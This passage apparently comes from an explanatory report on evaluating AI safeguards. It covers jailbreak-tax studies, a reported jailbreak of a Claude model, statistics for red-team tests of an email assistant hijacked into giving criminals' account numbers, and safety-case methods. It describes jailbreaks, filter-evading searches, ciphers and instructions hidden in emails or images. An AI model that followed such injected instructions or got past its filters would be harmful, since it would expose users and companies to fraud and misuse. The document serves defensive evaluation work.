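A jailbreak can produce a forbidden answer that is useless to the attacker because it is wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A model's instructions for a bomb are hard to check, so the researchers made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then used eight existing jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The answers were consistently less accurate than normal, by as much as 92%.

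Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this loss of ability, known as the jailbreak tax, shrinks as models improve, so it does less to protect the public when a jailbreak works. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models that were answering multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time, lost only 7.7%. Stronger models released since then may lose even less.

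The average also includes some clumsy attacks. The strongest attack, an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On three protected models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters. Some elaborate ciphers also got past the filters more than half the time, but they reduced the models' ability by about a third. A test that recorded only whether the filter blocked a request would not measure how much each attack weakened the model.

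Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. This advice seems right for questions with short answers. Performance may drop more on longer tasks, since a preliminary experiment with an AI agent found an average loss of 40% under some of the jailbreaks.

A correct answer may still give the attacker nothing new. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by basing the score partly on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rest of the score depends on how many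 kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

The lack of an agreed scale had consequences in June 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public entirely. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said after access resumed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and that it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

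The jailbreak tax doesn't protect the email assistant's owner, because the assistant needs little intelligence to repeat an account number. The company therefore still counts an attack email as successful if the assistant gives a clerk the criminals' account number, and it counts lost payments separately.

### What 500 failures rule out

The company judged the vendor's test by dividing three by the number of attempts. That rule comes from the chance that every attempt fails, which for 500 emails is *(1 − p)^500*. The testers find the highest value of *p* at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

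*(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in 20. The result is called a 95% upper bound.

The true rate could be zero, but this test can't reliably tell zero from 0.6%. At 0.6%, a group that sent 10,000 emails would hijack the assistant about 60 times. If one of the 500 test emails had worked, the upper bound would be about 0.95%. If 5,000 test emails had all failed, the bound would be 0.06%, which still allows about six hijacks in 10,000 emails.

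The bound holds only if the test emails resemble the ones criminals will send. Suppose the testers wrote ten emails and sent each one 50 times. If the assistant treats every copy alike, they have tested only ten emails, and as many as 26% of the emails they could have written might work.

The testers could also have left out a whole kind of attack. If 10% of the criminals' emails hide instructions in an attached image, and 5% of those succeed, the group gets 50 hijacks from 10,000 emails. A team that tests only plain text would never find this weakness, even if it sent a million emails.

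Criminals also send whatever has worked best, so their success rate may be well above the average for 500 assorted attempts. And if the program that checks the replies misses half of the hijacks, the upper bound doubles to 1.2%.

### Whether the attack would pay

The plan for testing one company had the criminal group send 24 careful emails. Suppose the group instead spends its $20,000 on sending 10,000 emails to companies that use the assistant. If 0.2% of the emails hijack the assistant and 5% of the hijacks lead to a payment of $50,000, the group's return is

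*10,000 × 0.2% × 5% × $50,000 = $50,000*

which leaves a profit of $30,000. If only 0.05% of the emails hijack the assistant, the return is $12,500 and the group loses $7,500. It breaks even at 0.08%.

All these rates are below 0.6%, so the 500 failures can't show whether the attack is profitable. The testers would have to send 3/0.0008 = 3,750 emails without a success to lower the upper bound to 0.08%.

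The 5% is the most doubtful number in the calculation. In the plan for one company, 20% of hijacks led to a lost payment, because the group had researched the supplier and the clerk. Bulk emails should be less convincing, but the criminals could use AI to tailor each one cheaply. If 20% of hijacks from bulk emails also led to a lost payment, the group would earn $50,000 even if only 0.05% of the emails hijacked the assistant. It would then make a profit of $30,000 instead of a loss of $7,500.

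The rule about phoning suppliers would move the figure in the opposite direction. The next table shows how the share of hijacks that lead to a payment affects the amount of testing the company needs.

| Share of hijacks that lead to a payment | Hijack rate at which the group breaks even | Test emails that must all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, with the telephone rule | 0.4% | 750 |
| 5% | 0.08% | 3,750 |
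| 20% | 0.02% | 15,000 |

With the telephone rule, the company is only 250 emails short of supporting its claim, so it should find out how often clerks follow the rule before it pays for thousands more attack emails.

These returns are averages, and a single group's results can vary a lot. At a hijack rate of 0.2%, the group can expect 20 hijacks and one payment, but it has about a 37% chance of receiving nothing. Some groups would give up after an attack that is profitable on average happened to fail for them, while others would start after hearing of someone else's success.

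### From red-team effort to risk

Counting emails works for a crime that takes minutes. A novice who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon might need answers over several months, so the developer needs to know how much the safeguards would slow him down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could estimate this from a red team's work.

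A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Clymer and colleagues' version covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It converts the red team's effort into risk as follows:

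1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer records their time and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and a second team finds out how hard it is to get a new account.
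4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much time an attacker would lose in getting a given number of answers.
5. It adds this delay to the time the attack would take with an unrestricted model, then estimates how many novices would persist for that long.

If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day, he could get them all from an unrestricted model in *r/Q* days. Safeguards add a delay of *E* days. Clymer and colleagues assume that he is as likely to succeed after *r/Q + E* days with safeguards as after *r/Q* days without them.

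Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year. Each needs 90 answers, which would take 30 days at three a day without safeguards. The safeguards add 60 days. Only those who persist to the end have any chance of success, and that chance is 10%.

| | Time needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 150 days | 4% | 0.4 |
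| Assistant without safeguards | 30 days | 50% | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 days | 10% | 1 |

The assistant adds 4.6 successes a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them. Multiplying each number by the damage per success gives the added risk, which the developer compares with a limit it set beforehand.

The estimate of persistence is the weakest part, because a red team can't measure it. If 20% of novices would continue for 90 days, the assistant with safeguards adds 1.6 successes a year instead of 0.6. Clymer and colleagues would get this number by surveying experts, who have probably met very few of these novices.

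The delay is uncertain too. Clymer and colleagues want a red team whose members are "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors". They would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay bonuses for success, and exclude anyone with shares in the developer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise argues that a test that finds no problems is easier to trust when testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training. But an attacker who stole the model would have the same advantages.

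A red team that is better than the average novice may still be worse than the best of the thousands of people who try a public product. If one of them publishes a jailbreak, every novice can skip most of the delay. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers once took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, but needed several hours on later models. That is an improvement, but a few hours hardly matter in a 30-day project. Most of the delay would have to come from bans, from repairs to the safeguards, or from novices being much slower than the institute's experts.

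Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this by testing continuously after release and giving the developer a month to fix a problem or restrict access. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak takes three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month is fast enough. They warn that the argument is harder to make when an attacker can do serious harm quickly or with only a few requests. Payment fraud is an example, since the money could be gone the same day.

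The model also assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by saving time, but it might let someone do something they could not do alone in any amount of time. The safeguards in the test also have to match those in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A red team that attacked only the public product would not have found this gap.

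Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. To use it, a developer has to write down how long it expects attackers to persist, which lets others dispute the number. The developer could choose a cautious value at every step, but the researchers worry that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

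### What governments and developers ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute also recommends that outsiders gather the evidence or check it. It considers it valuable for the first step to name "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". A developer that did this would have to say which attackers its safety claim covers, such as a curious teenager or a state.

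The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. That chapter, the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that these providers "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", including after release. CSET calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models against "a range of foreseeable harms".

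According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the required methods include simulations and adversarial testing, and developers must judge the results against risk tiers with built-in safety margins. Developers can sensibly use these margins to allow for differences between testers and attackers, such as the number of queries each can make.

AI companies also publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They note that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account, so the wording about attackers could have legal consequences.

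Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes different attackers for different dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. Anthropic writes in a footnote that it focuses on "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors".

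This is more specific than most statements about attackers, but it describes who might misuse the model, not who should test it. At a higher level of AI capability, Anthropic wants its red team to find potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That standard demands great skill, but bounty hunters are also stand-ins for real attackers, and a team that outperforms them could still differ from a real weapons programme in its patience, money or methods. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers".

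### A statement of limits

Under guidance from DOT&E, a US military test plan has to identify any serious limitations that come from poor representation of the threat and explain how the testers will reduce them. If some limitations remain, the evaluation of a space system must include "appropriate realism and confidence caveats". The email assistant's testers could put a similar statement directly under their headline result:

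> This test represents a criminal group of three people with $20,000 who send emails in bulk to companies that use the assistant. It does not represent a state intelligence service, a dishonest employee, or criminals who spend weeks deceiving one clerk. The testers sent 500 different emails, and none made the assistant give a false account number. If criminals send similar emails, the true success rate is probably below 0.6% (95% upper bound). The attack could be profitable at any rate above 0.08%, so this result does not show that it would lose money. The test has five known limitations. First, the testers used 500 practice queries and the group could probably make 2,000, so the true rate may be higher. The testers will use the other 1,500 before the company switches the assistant on. Second, the testers sent only plain text. The true rate may be higher for images and attachments, which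 a second team will test in January. Third, the testers bypassed the spam filter and have not corrected for this, so the true rate for each email sent is probably lower. Fourth, the company assumed that 5% of hijacks lead to a payment. If the figure is 20%, the group breaks even at 0.02%. The finance department will measure how often clerks telephone suppliers. Fifth, the description of the group combines evidence about ordinary fraud with researchers' demonstrations, and the effect on the result is unknown. The company will review the description every three months. The result applies to the version of the assistant tested in December 2026 and expires after three months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or its filters.

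On this evidence, the finance director might reasonably let the assistant summarise email but not answer questions about bank details until the testers have finished. She could not have made that decision from the result the vendor is most likely to quote, "0 of 500 attacks succeeded".
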